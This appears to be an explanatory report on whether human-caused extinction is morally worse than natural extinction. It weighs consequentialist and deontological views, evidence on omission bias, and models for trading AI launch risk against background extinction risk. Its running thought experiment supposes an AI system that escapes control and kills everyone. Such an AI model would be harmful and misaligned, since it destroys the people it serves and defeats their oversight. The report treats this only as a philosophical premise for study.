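# Is human-caused extinction morally worse than natural extinction? The consequentialist denial, the replies and AI development

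## What does it mean to say that the cause of extinction makes no moral difference?

Human extinction could have a natural cause, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, or a human one, such as a nuclear war, the release of an engineered virus or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that escapes human control. Some philosophers hold the cause-neutral view, that whether the cause is natural or human makes no moral difference in itself. Opponents reply that imposing a deadly risk on other people differs morally from failing to remove a natural one. But "no moral difference" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement depends on which one a writer means.

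Two imagined worlds have the same history up to a certain day. In the asteroid world, an asteroid that nobody had seen or could have stopped kills everyone that day, quickly and painlessly. In the AI world, an AI system kills everyone on the same day, just as quickly and painlessly, and the company that built it knew it might do this. The system stops working soon afterwards, so neither world has a successor to humanity. In both worlds, the same people lose the same remaining years of life, and the same future generations never exist.

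Someone who thinks the cause is irrelevant might mean only that the AI world and the asteroid world are equally bad, so that an impartial observer would have no reason to hope for one over the other. This report calls that claim equal badness. A stronger claim, equal reason, is that everyone has as much reason to prevent the AI world as the asteroid world, if prevention takes the same effort and resources and is as likely to work. A third claim, exchange, is that a person may trade a probability of one outcome for an equal probability of the other, for example by creating a 1% chance of the AI world if that removes a 1% chance of the asteroid world.

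Writers often treat these claims as one, probably because they do go together in consequentialism, a popular family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcomes are. On this view, a surgeon who could save five dying patients with the organs of one healthy patient ought to kill the healthy one if there are no other effects to consider. Let L be the loss in either of the two worlds. A consequentialist who weighs outcomes by their probability counts a probability p of either world as an expected loss of p × L. A trade that removes one expected loss of p × L and adds another leaves the total unchanged, so if only outcomes count, nothing can be wrong with the trade.

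### Reasons and constraints

Outside consequentialism, equal badness can be true while equal reason and exchange are false. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. A deontologist would say that the surgeon must not kill the healthy patient, even though five people will otherwise die.

The two sides differ partly in the kinds of reasons they recognise. An agent-neutral reason gives everyone the same aim, while an agent-relative reason gives different people different aims. The terms are the philosopher Derek Parfit's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates them with a phone call. If someone has reason to phone a friend because the call would make somebody happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and a call to a stranger would do as well. If the reason is that the call would make the caller's own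 friend happy, it is agent-relative, because other callers have other friends.

Parents have weightier agent-relative reasons. Most people think that a parent may save her own child even if that means not saving two others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) notes. They can think this without believing that one death is worse than two.

Someone can also have stronger reason to prevent one of the two worlds even if neither is worse. An engineer at the company who can switch the system on shares whatever reason everyone else has to want the asteroid stopped. She may also have a reason of her own not to switch the system on, because if it kills everyone, she will have killed them. If so, she has stronger reason to prevent the AI world than the asteroid world. The claim that there is equal reason to prevent both is then false of her, even if it is true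 of an astronomer with no part in either event.

Constraints can make Exchange fail even where the reasons for prevention are equal. A constraint is a moral limit on what one may do to others, even to bring about a better outcome. For instance, a constraint against stealing forbids a theft that would prevent five other thefts. Consequentialists find this puzzling, because if theft is bad, fewer thefts seem better than more. A deontologist can answer that each person's aim is to avoid stealing, whatever other people do, or that the reason against stealing is not a reason to reduce the number of thefts.

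Imagine, then, a device that removes a 1% chance of the asteroid world and, by its own working, creates a 1% chance of the AI world. The total danger stays the same. One can grant that the two outcomes are equally bad, and that everyone has as much reason to head off the one as the other, and still hold that nobody may turn the device on, because whoever does so puts billions of people in danger by their own act. (Whether a rule against killing reaches a mere chance of killing is a further dispute.)

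Deontologists disagree about how strict such constraints are. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, contrast the Roman Catholic teaching that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person with the view that constraints always matter a great deal but can be overridden, especially when nothing else would avoid catastrophe. On the milder view, exchange is still false, because it is not acceptable to take on a chance of the AI world to remove an equal chance of the asteroid world. But some unequal trades might be acceptable, such as taking on a 1% chance of the AI world to remove a 10% chance of the asteroid world.

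### Bad outcomes and wrong acts

The badness of an outcome and the wrongness of an act are separate questions. The asteroid world is a terrible outcome even if nobody in it did anything wrong. If equal badness is true, the AI world is no worse an outcome, but it contains a company that knowingly risked every life on Earth.

Philosophers who study the value of humanity's future often consider only how good or bad outcomes are. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares possible worlds by a standard of goodness that reflects nobody's particular perspective, does not assume consequentialism, and sets aside questions of right action. Work of this kind could support the claim that human-caused and natural extinction are equally bad, but it could not settle whether anyone may trade one risk for another.

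An act can also be wrong without any bad outcome. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recounts that three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but still called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test. Physicists now know that the explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge did not know that. The good outcome doesn't settle whether they acted wrongly, which depends on what they knew and what they were entitled to risk.

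Some consequentialists count wrongs as part of the outcome. On what Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", the violation of a right is bad in itself, like pain and death. Someone who held this view could say that the AI world is worse than the asteroid world, because it contains billions of violated rights as well as billions of deaths. So a consequentialist need not accept even that the two worlds are equally bad. That claim requires a separate argument that a death is equally bad whatever causes it.

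### An asteroid that someone could have stopped

The two worlds make the contrast between natural and human-caused extinction look clearer than it usually is. According to the Mises Institute's *Anti-life Ethics*, the philosopher Roger Crisp imagined an asteroid that will wipe out all life unless you push a button to deflect it, and wondered whether the world contains so much suffering that perhaps you shouldn't. If nobody pushes the button, it is unclear whether the extinction is natural. Humans did not cause the asteroid, but the deaths depend on a human decision, as they do in the AI world.

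Small changes to the story make the label even harder to apply. Suppose a government had cancelled the deflection programme years earlier to save money, or a saboteur had cut the wires the night before. The saboteur looks very much like a killer, even though the asteroid causes the deaths. Whether the government looks more like the saboteur or a bystander depends on how one draws the line between doing and allowing (causing a harm and failing to prevent one that comes from elsewhere).

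Humans can also cause extinction innocently. Häggström remarks that anyone who crosses a street runs a tiny risk of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and cites the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War. Decker's *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a similar example, in which someone plays outside and catches a disease that goes on to kill everybody. A human would have caused such an extinction, but for most deontologists it would surely have more in common with the asteroid world than with the AI world, since nobody knowingly put anyone else in serious danger.

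*Not all extinctions are equal* tries to separate these features by grading extinction scenarios for suffering, consent, design, legitimacy and reversibility. Misaligned AI (a system whose goals diverge from those its makers intended) and an asteroid impact get the same grade on everything except legitimacy, where AI is marked "absent" and the asteroid gets a dash. The dash makes sense if no one could have deflected the asteroid, but if a government could have, one can ask by what authority it let the asteroid hit.

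### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. It includes both the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of that life's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never falls. The two are easily confused. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh defined extinction as the complete loss of the human species, with no survivors and no recovery, and then gave its probability as 1 in 6 over the coming century, using an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe. The figure for extinction is lower, because it excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose much of their potential.

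The difference matters for the cause-neutral view because the usual argument for that view starts from the claim that all deaths are equally bad. A permanent tyranny might cause no more deaths than a free society would have had, and then the argument would not apply to it.

Extinction need not be an existential catastrophe on the definition just given. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* describes a "catastrophe of replacement", in which AI systems take humanity's place and intelligence from Earth can still spread across the universe. This would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but it would not be the loss of an astronomically large future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of. An asteroid leaves no such successor. Real cases of human-caused and natural extinction may therefore differ in how bad they are. A defender of the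 cause-neutral view can accept this, because the difference comes from what follows the deaths, not from who caused them. This is why the AI system in the two-worlds example has to break down, so that it leaves no successor either.

### Why the question arises for AI

Companies that develop AI already accept some risk to everyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, has estimated that there is a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The founders explained in a letter, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled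 out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), that they started the company in large part to "help the world realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers".

Other defenders of going ahead with AI point to dangers that exist without it. In the 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, gives a probability of about 2% that the race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher probability that it plays a central part in saving humanity. Aaronson estimates that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was far above 2% even without AI, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change, the collapse of ecosystems or something else. Aaronson favours continuing AI research with extreme caution.

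The 2% in this argument is for extinction, but the larger figure is for existential catastrophe. To the extent that the dangers Aaronson names threaten extinction, they are part of background extinction risk, the chance of extinction from all sources other than AI. They are not part of natural extinction risk, which covers only events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

The argument also needs more than the claim that human-caused and natural extinction are equally bad. Other dangers don't justify adding a new one unless AI would reduce them. Even if it would, the argument also needs a principle like exchange, which permits developers to endanger people in one way in return for making them safer in another. Häggström, who thinks the present risk from AI is well into double-digit percentages, notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has asked few if any of the eight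 billion people whose lives are at stake for permission.

Decker instead compares extinction with everyday deaths from ageing, disease and accident. Everyone now alive will die whether or not humanity survives, and Decker thinks that only advanced AI offers a plausible way out. On this account, extinction is "not something special", since it only changes the timing of deaths that were coming anyway. This comparison would keep whatever force it has even if no asteroid ever came near the Earth.

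## Why think a death is equally bad whatever causes it?

A person who dies in a lightning strike and a person who dies at the hands of a murderer lose the same thing, which is the rest of their life. The case for the cause-neutral view starts from this observation, and it can take the form of a short argument:

1. A death is bad because of what the person who dies loses.
2. What the person loses is the same whatever the cause of death.
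3. The reasons for and against an act that makes a death more or less likely depend only on how bad the death would be and how much the act changes its probability.
4. So equal chances of equal losses count equally, whatever would cause them.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support equal badness, the claim that the AI world is no worse than the asteroid world. Extinction also prevents future lives, but it prevents the same ones in both worlds. Premise 3 connects the badness of deaths to what people should do. A weaker version, limited to reasons to prevent deaths, would support equal reason. Exchange, the claim that a person may trade one risk for an equal one, requires the full version. Deontologists reject the full version because they think the reasons against killing someone go beyond the badness of the death.

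Premise 1 has to mean that only the victim's loss matters, which isn't obvious. Most people would rather hear that a friend had died in an accident than that she was murdered. A defender of the argument can attribute this preference to the anger and fear that murder causes, which harm the survivors but don't make the death itself any worse. Extinction leaves no survivors to suffer these harms. An opponent will say that the murder also wronged the friend, and that this wrong was bad in addition to her death, whether or not anyone was left to resent it.

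### The argument in the AI debate

Decker poses the cause-neutral conclusion as a question in the subtitle of *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*: if we are all going to die anyway, why care very much why it happens? Decker reaches it by a different argument, comparing death to a night's sleep and holding that once it comes it is "a matter of complete indifference to us". On that view, deaths are equally bad whatever causes them because no death is bad for the person who has died.

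This makes it harder to explain why escaping death through AI would be worth a substantial risk of extinction. Decker answers that people now alive want to go on living and would accept some risk of death for immortality. But the same people would presumably also rather die in forty years than next year. A commenter on the post similarly argued that if the welfare of people now alive is the standard, then reshuffling their deaths is "a really big deal". The argument from the victim's loss avoids this problem, since it implies that the victim usually loses more by dying early than late.

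Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* comes closer to premise 3. Barnett can see why a deontologist would find it troubling to speed up AI, but puts little weight on the distinction between doing and allowing, especially in this case. Barnett states this position without arguing for it.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan gave an argument in a 1993 passage quoted in Stafforini's collection *doing and allowing*. Suppose you must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. McMahan found it hard to believe that how you act on that one occasion could matter more than all the extra life lost if you refuse to kill.

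Anyone who thinks that the surgeon must not cut up one patient to save five will disagree. Even if McMahan is right, the argument only limits how much the way of acting can matter, without showing that it doesn't matter at all. The device from the earlier example leaves the total danger unchanged, so no extra life is at stake either way, and even a slight additional reason against killing would be enough to leave it switched off.

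### Two drownings

A famous pair of invented cases seems to show that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, imagined a man called Smith who will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. Smith sneaks into the bathroom and drowns the boy. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he walks in, the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. The cases differ only in that Smith killed the boy and Jones let him die. If killing were worse in itself, Jones could say in his defence that he only stood there, but Rachels thought this defence had no weight.

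Rachels also explained why people believe that killing is worse than letting die. The killings they hear about are mostly murders, often for gain, while the people they hear of letting someone die are mostly doctors acting out of kindness, so they attribute the badness of the killers' motives to killing itself. Rachels allowed that killing and letting die may have different consequences in a particular case, and denied only that the difference between them matters morally in itself.

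A later article, Rachels's *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), makes a general argument similar to the numbered one above. Rachels argued that killing is wrong mainly because the victim loses a good, his life. Someone whom others let die loses the same good. Grief and hardship among survivors are secondary reasons, and they too are the same in both cases. If the reasons are the same, neither killing nor letting die is worse than the other. Rachels admitted that the claim of sameness has only inductive support, so someone might still find a difference that everyone had overlooked.

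The verdict on Smith and Jones is hard to dispute, but it may not generalize to other cases. In *The additive fallacy*, Shelly Kagan (1988) attacked the step from one pair of cases to all cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains the objection, Rachels assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This would follow if an act's moral status were a sum to which each factor contributed a fixed positive or negative amount. Kagan asked why the factors should be added rather than, say, multiplied.

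A factor can matter in some cases and not in others. A promise to return a book matters a good deal if the owner wants it back, but it makes no difference if the owner has since told you to keep it. Nobody would conclude from the second case that promises never matter.

Kagan also pointed out that one can construct a pair of cases with the opposite result. Rachels discusses one from the philosopher Richard Trammell. In the first case, somebody will steal $1,000 from you unless you shoot a stranger. In the second, a stranger will die unless you pay $1,000. Shooting the stranger seems much worse than refusing to pay, although in both cases you keep your money and the stranger dies. Rachels shared this intuition but had little confidence in it, because the outcomes are the same. That reply assumes that only outcomes count, which is the point in dispute. A single pair of cases cannot settle whether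 killing is worse than letting die, since the drownings suggest that it is not and Trammell's cases suggest that it is.

The drownings also differ from the two worlds. Rachels held that you let someone die only if you could have saved them, so nobody alive today let Stalin die. Nobody in the asteroid world could have stopped the asteroid, so nobody there is in Jones's position. Jones is more like a government that could have deflected the asteroid and chose not to. Even then, Smith and Jones both want the child dead, and that may be why Jones seems as bad as Smith. A company that takes a 1% chance of killing everyone doesn't want anyone to die.

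### How people judge human-caused harm

Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, ran four experiments on whether people judge a harm differently when humans cause it. Participants judged the same bad outcome, such as the same number of birds dying in an oil spill, more negatively if humans had caused it than if nature had. They also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks. The feelings that the hazard aroused statistically accounted for the whole difference in how participants judged the outcomes. Siegrist and Sütterlin concluded that people judge hazards by feeling, which can lead to biased and riskier decisions.

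Some of this may come from a fondness for nature. Siegrist and Berthold (2024), in *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, asked 531 people in Germany how far they agreed with 14 statements, including "What comes from nature cannot be bad in principle". People who agreed more also tended to see more danger in pesticides, preservatives, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. Agreement was less strongly linked to how dangerous people thought lightning strikes, swimming accidents and other natural hazards were. The survey can't show that the attitude causes the fear, and pesticides differ from lightning in many ways besides their origin. But someone who fears pesticides because they believe nature is good isn't applying a moral rule about killing.

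Other experiments compare harmful acts with harmful omissions. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe one from 1991 about John, a tennis player who expects to lose to the champion Ivan Lendl. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the restaurant's salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl chooses it himself while John says nothing. Of 33 participants, 10 thought that John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought that silence was worse. The other 23 saw no difference, which agrees with Rachels's view.

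The 1991 participants compared the endings side by side, which might have prompted some to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans and showed each only one ending. Participants still rated the harmful act as more immoral, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought John intended the harm more, and did more to cause it, when he spoke up. Some of the harsher judgement may therefore rest on a guess about John's intentions.

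*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, reports an average difference of similar size, 0.45 standard deviations (with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77). The difference was larger when participants judged morality and blame than when they made decisions. Some signs suggested that journals had favoured positive results, but the difference remained after most corrections for this.

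The best-known decisions in this literature concern vaccines. In Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill, and participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept anything below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set a limit well below 9, and the reluctant ones would accept about 5 on average. Some would accept no risk at all. Participants were even more reluctant if the deaths fell within a special risk group, although the overall probability was the same and no test could show whether a child belonged to it.

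Parents show the same reluctance outside the laboratory. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers to a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine. Baron and Ritov report that mothers with a stronger omission bias were more likely to resist vaccination. According to KVNF (2015), an American public radio station, parents who objected to the combined vaccine that covers whooping cough would, on average, accept the imaginary flu vaccine only if it killed no more than 2.4 children in 10,000.

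### Bias or moral judgement?

Baron and Ritov call the preference for omissions a bias because it keeps people from achieving their goals. That description seems fair for the parent in the vaccine experiment, whose goal is presumably to keep the child alive, but less fair for someone who also aims not to kill anyone.

Baron and Ritov give the example of scientists who considered seeding hurricanes, which means dropping chemicals into the clouds to weaken the storm. Some people opposed this even if it would reduce the total harm, because a seeded hurricane would hurt different people and the decision makers would be responsible for that. Baron and Ritov count this as another case of the bias. A deontologist could reply that the objectors had noticed something important, and that seeding a hurricane is a trade of natural harm for human-caused harm much like the one that exchange permits.

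A larger experiment gives some support to Baron and Ritov. Scientific American describes an online study in which 2,400 participants imagined a flu outbreak with a 10% chance of causing death and a vaccine with a 5% chance of being fatal. Some chose for themselves, while others played a parent, a doctor or a medical director who had to choose for other people. The participants who chose for themselves were the least willing to pick the vaccine. If the reluctance came from a rule against killing others, one would expect it to be strongest in the people who chose for others. (Doctors and parents also have special duties to keep people alive, which may have pushed the other way.)

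The reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when Ritov and Baron told participants that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. Baron and Ritov suggest that participants then stopped thinking of vaccine deaths and flu deaths as two separate quantities. This result is harder to interpret because a deontologist would also expect it, given that such a vaccine leaves no child worse off. Trades between extinction risks rarely meet that condition, since an AI system that kills everyone most likely kills people whom no asteroid would have killed.

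The clearest evidence of error comes from a task with a right answer, in which the psychologists Ames and Fiske asked people to add up a list of damages. People who believed that someone had caused the harm on purpose overestimated the sum, even when they could earn money by being accurate, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*.

Legal training doesn't seem to remove the related tendency to see deliberate harms as greater than accidental ones. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a control group rated how harmful various acts were from 1 to 9. The researchers had matched the accidental and intentional harms for severity, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more harmful. The gap was wider among the judges and attorneys because they rated accidental harms lower than the control group did.

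Blame, then, affects people's estimates of damage. This matters for equal badness because someone who feels that the AI world is a worse outcome than the asteroid world may partly be feeling anger at the company, which is a poor guide to how much anyone has lost. The same evidence is much less relevant to premise 3, because a judgment that the company acted wrongly can't be checked against a correct total, and the anger may be entirely deserved.

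People don't always react more strongly to human-caused harm. Jarrett (2011), in *Why are we less willing to help the victims of man-made disaster?*, reports research by Hanna Zagefka and colleagues, who first gave 76 people one of two accounts of an imaginary flood, caused either by a violent storm or by the island's badly built dams. People were more willing to give money to the victims of the natural disaster, because they tended to hold victims of man-made disasters partly responsible. It would be odd to take this as evidence that natural deaths are worse. Ordinary reactions mix blame, sympathy and fear, and they give neither side much support until someone explains which of them to trust.

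### Counting violated rights

Consequentialism doesn't require premise 1 either. It leaves open what makes an outcome good, so a consequentialist can hold that violated rights make an outcome worse, as deaths do.

Nozick described the "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) mainly to reject it. On this view, we should minimise the total violation of rights, so an official should punish an innocent man if this would calm a mob about to kill many others. Nozick instead treated rights as constraints, so the official must not punish the innocent man even to prevent the killings.

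The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more sympathetic to counting rights as part of the outcome. In the 1982 article "Rights and Agency", Sen imagined a gang that plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. His friend Donna can warn him only if she breaks into another man's room to find out where Ali has gone. If only welfare counted, and the gang were large enough and enjoyed the beating enough, the beating might come out as the better result. A strict constraint against violating anyone's rights would protect Ali in theory, but would also stop Donna from breaking in. Sen's solution was to count the violation of Ali's right as a bad thing in itself, and a worse one than the invasion of the other man's privacy, so that Donna ought to break in. (Sen also let the value of an outcome depend on who is judging it, which makes room for agent-relative reasons.)

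On a view like Sen's, the rate at which one risk may be traded for the other depends on how much worse the violated rights make the AI world. Let L again be the loss in either world, and V the badness of the violated rights in the AI world. A 1% chance of the asteroid world then counts as 0.01 × L, and a 1% chance of the AI world as 0.01 × (L + V). If V is a quarter of L, creating a 1% chance of the AI world is worthwhile only if it removes more than a 1.25% chance of the asteroid world. Exchange at equal odds is then false, but trades are still acceptable at a high enough rate. These would include building a dangerous AI system to stop a rival from building a more dangerous one, which Nozick's constraints would rule out.

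A choice between two rescues suggests that V is at most very small. Suppose that two hikers are each in the path of a rolling boulder, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. Rain loosened one boulder and a would-be murderer pushed the other. If a violated right makes a death a worse outcome, the rescuer should save the would-be murderer's target. Most people would probably say that she might as well toss a coin. A defender of Sen's approach can answer that the violation matters just enough to break a tie. But then V is tiny compared with L, and the rate of exchange is again almost one for one.

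### Indirect reasons

Someone who sets V at zero can still have practical reasons, such as deterrence, to treat human-made risks differently. The threat of a fine may well stop a company from taking a risk, whereas natural risks such as asteroids can't be deterred. Extinction would leave nobody to punish the company, so it has to be penalised for taking the risk, before any extinction occurs. If penalties work, the same effort may prevent more deaths when aimed at human-made dangers. This is compatible with equal reason, which compares cases where prevention takes the same effort and is as likely to succeed.

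Rachels gives another practical reason, though he offers it to explain why people believe killing is worse, without assuming that they are right. People who live comfortably can easily avoid killing anyone, and they would be in danger if others didn't regard killing as very bad, so a strict ban on killing protects them a great deal and burdens them little. Rachels thought this showed the belief to be self-serving. A consequentialist can accept that and still want to keep the ban, because it prevents killings with little burden.

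Letting one company take a 1% chance of killing everyone also sets a precedent that makes it harder for a government to refuse the next company. Small risks add up when repeated. If each gamble independently has a probability p of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of n gambles does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten gambles, 39% after fifty and 63% after a hundred.

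A defender of exchange may reply that total risk need not rise if each gamble removes as much risk as it adds. But that depends on the estimates being right, and the people who make them often stand to profit from going ahead. Also, if ten companies assess the same danger and any of them can act alone, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to act first. A cause-neutral consequentialist might therefore demand a wide margin, and accept a 1% risk from AI only if AI seems to remove a 5% or 10% risk elsewhere.

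None of these reasons would apply to a single gamble that set no precedent and whose odds everyone knew. They could also be outweighed if the gamble removed a large enough danger. But equal trades can't be repeated forever, because each one leaves less risk to remove. If the chance of extinction by asteroid is far below 1% to begin with, eliminating it wouldn't offset even one gamble with a 1% risk of extinction.

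## How would AI risk be traded against background extinction risk?

Delaying advanced AI would give researchers longer to make it safe, but humanity would meanwhile stay exposed to asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, some of which a safe and powerful AI system might be able to prevent. Developers may be in a similar position to a climber stranded on a ledge below loose rocks. She can jump to a sheltered ledge, but she might fall. Resting first would make the jump safer, but rocks may come down while she rests.

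McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses Nick Bostrom's terms for the two kinds of danger. A state risk, like the falling rocks, accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts. A step risk, which other writers call a transition risk, comes from a single event, like the jump. Someone who takes the cause-neutral view and accepts exchange can weigh the two directly against each other to decide how long to wait.

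### When to launch

The simplest model assumes a constant chance h each year that something other than AI ends humanity. Let x(T) be the chance that an AI system launched T years from now does so, and suppose that a safe launch removes h for good. Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−hT) and the launch with probability 1 − x(T), so its overall chance of survival is

S(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − x(T)).

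Waiting longer shrinks the first factor at the rate h and, if AI is getting safer, increases the second. Differentiating S shows that waiting pays as long as

−x′(T) / (1 − x(T)) > h,

where x′(T) is the yearly change in AI risk. The left-hand side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch. If a year's wait cuts AI risk from 10% to 9%, for example, the chance of a safe launch rises from 90% to 91%. That is a proportional gain of about 1.1%, so the wait is worthwhile if h is below 1.1% a year.

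Binder published a model of this kind in 2021 and reached the same condition. As Bostrom (2026) summarises it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If AI risk falls at a proportional rate r and the background hazard is h, this happens when AI risk reaches h / (r + h). In Binder's example, the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, so the best time to launch is when AI risk is about 1%. Developers who started with a 10% risk would have to wait a little over twenty years. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

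Individual governments may be willing to gamble sooner, since each faces dangers of its own. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch AI once AI risk fell to about 9%. Binder warned that publishing a new safety technique could therefore increase the danger, if it made AI safe enough for such a government to launch but not safe enough for humanity to gain from the launch.

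In Binder's model, it is also right to launch eventually, however dangerous the system, if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. A constant yearly risk is certain to end humanity sooner or later, so even a small chance of permanent safety is better. But if the yearly risk is small, extinction may be a very long way off.

### Humanity's survival record

Nobody can measure the natural extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* from past cases, because there are none. Adding up the known natural dangers would leave out any that scientists haven't discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked instead how high the rate could be, given that the species has survived for at least 200,000 years. Ord explained the idea to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.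 If the natural risk were 1% a century, humanity would have had almost no chance of getting through 2,000 centuries. (The chance is 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million.)

With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). The chance of surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million if μ were 1 in 14,000, and about one in ten if μ were 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared these chances with those at a rate so low that survival was almost guaranteed. They concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

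The second bound is much less secure than the first. If the rate were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of lasting this long. That differs from the chance that the rate is that high, which also depends on how plausible such a rate was to begin with.

A longer record gives a tighter bound. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier humans such as *Homo erectus*, has survived for about two million years, which suggests a natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. This assumes that the survival of the whole genus is the right measure, although several of its species died out.

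However, if a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, any species that studies its own past will find a long record of survival, even if most species like it died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how a species comes to make scientific observations: through a single chance step, a step that becomes more likely over time, several steps in sequence, or the passage of a fixed period.

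In the model with a single chance step, the bounds never rise by more than a factor of two, even if the step would normally take billions of years. This is because if extinction usually came quickly, the few species that developed science in time would have developed it quickly too. If species typically lasted 1,000 years, most scientists would find that their species had existed for about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

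The bounds don't hold if an early start to science was practically impossible, for example because a fixed period had to pass first. In that case, humanity's long record of survival is no evidence of a low extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, partly because the timing of human development has varied so much. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and Western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but signs of it in parts of Africa date from as early as 164,000 years ago.

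Evidence from other species is less open to this worry, since human scientists could exist whether or not some other mammal had died out. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. That is below both bounds based on *Homo sapiens* but slightly above the one based on the whole genus.

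### How much waiting natural risk allows

At 1 in 14,000 a year, natural extinction risk takes about 140 years to add up to one percentage point. At 1 in 87,000 a year it takes about 870 years, and at the bound derived from the genus *Homo* it takes about 8,700. So if asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events were the only dangers in the meantime, a cause-neutral consequentialist should be willing to wait centuries to cut AI risk by one percentage point.

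If waiting one year cuts AI risk from 10% to 9%, the reduction is nearly 1,000 times the natural risk for that year at the second bound. The real ratio is probably larger, because the bounds are upper limits on natural risk. Ord estimates the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, one percentage point of AI risk equals about 10,000 years of natural risk.

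Suppose instead that the choice is between launching now, at a 10% risk, and never launching. At the second bound, natural risk would take about 9,000 years to add up to 10%. Someone who wants humanity to survive the next 1,000 or 5,000 years should not launch if doing so removes only natural risk.

Natural extinction risk alone therefore gives almost no reason to hurry. It could justify hurrying only if waiting made AI almost no safer. At the second bound and an AI risk of 10%, each year of delay would have to reduce AI risk by less than about a thousandth of a percentage point.

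### Other human-made dangers

The survival record can't be used to estimate the risk from dangers that earlier humans didn't face. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk.

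Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a century, which Leigh misapplied to extinction, comes from the 2020 book *The Precipice*. It includes a 1 in 10 chance of a catastrophe from AI. Subtracting that leaves about 6.7% for everything else, or 0.067 percentage points a year if the risk is spread evenly. One point of AI risk is then worth only about 15 years of background risk. (If the risks are independent, the remainder is 7.4% and the answer is closer to 13 years.)

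Even so, if waiting a year cuts AI risk from 10% to 9%, the wait lowers extinction risk about 16 times as much as the extra year of background risk raises it. Waiting 20 years for the same improvement would increase extinction risk overall.

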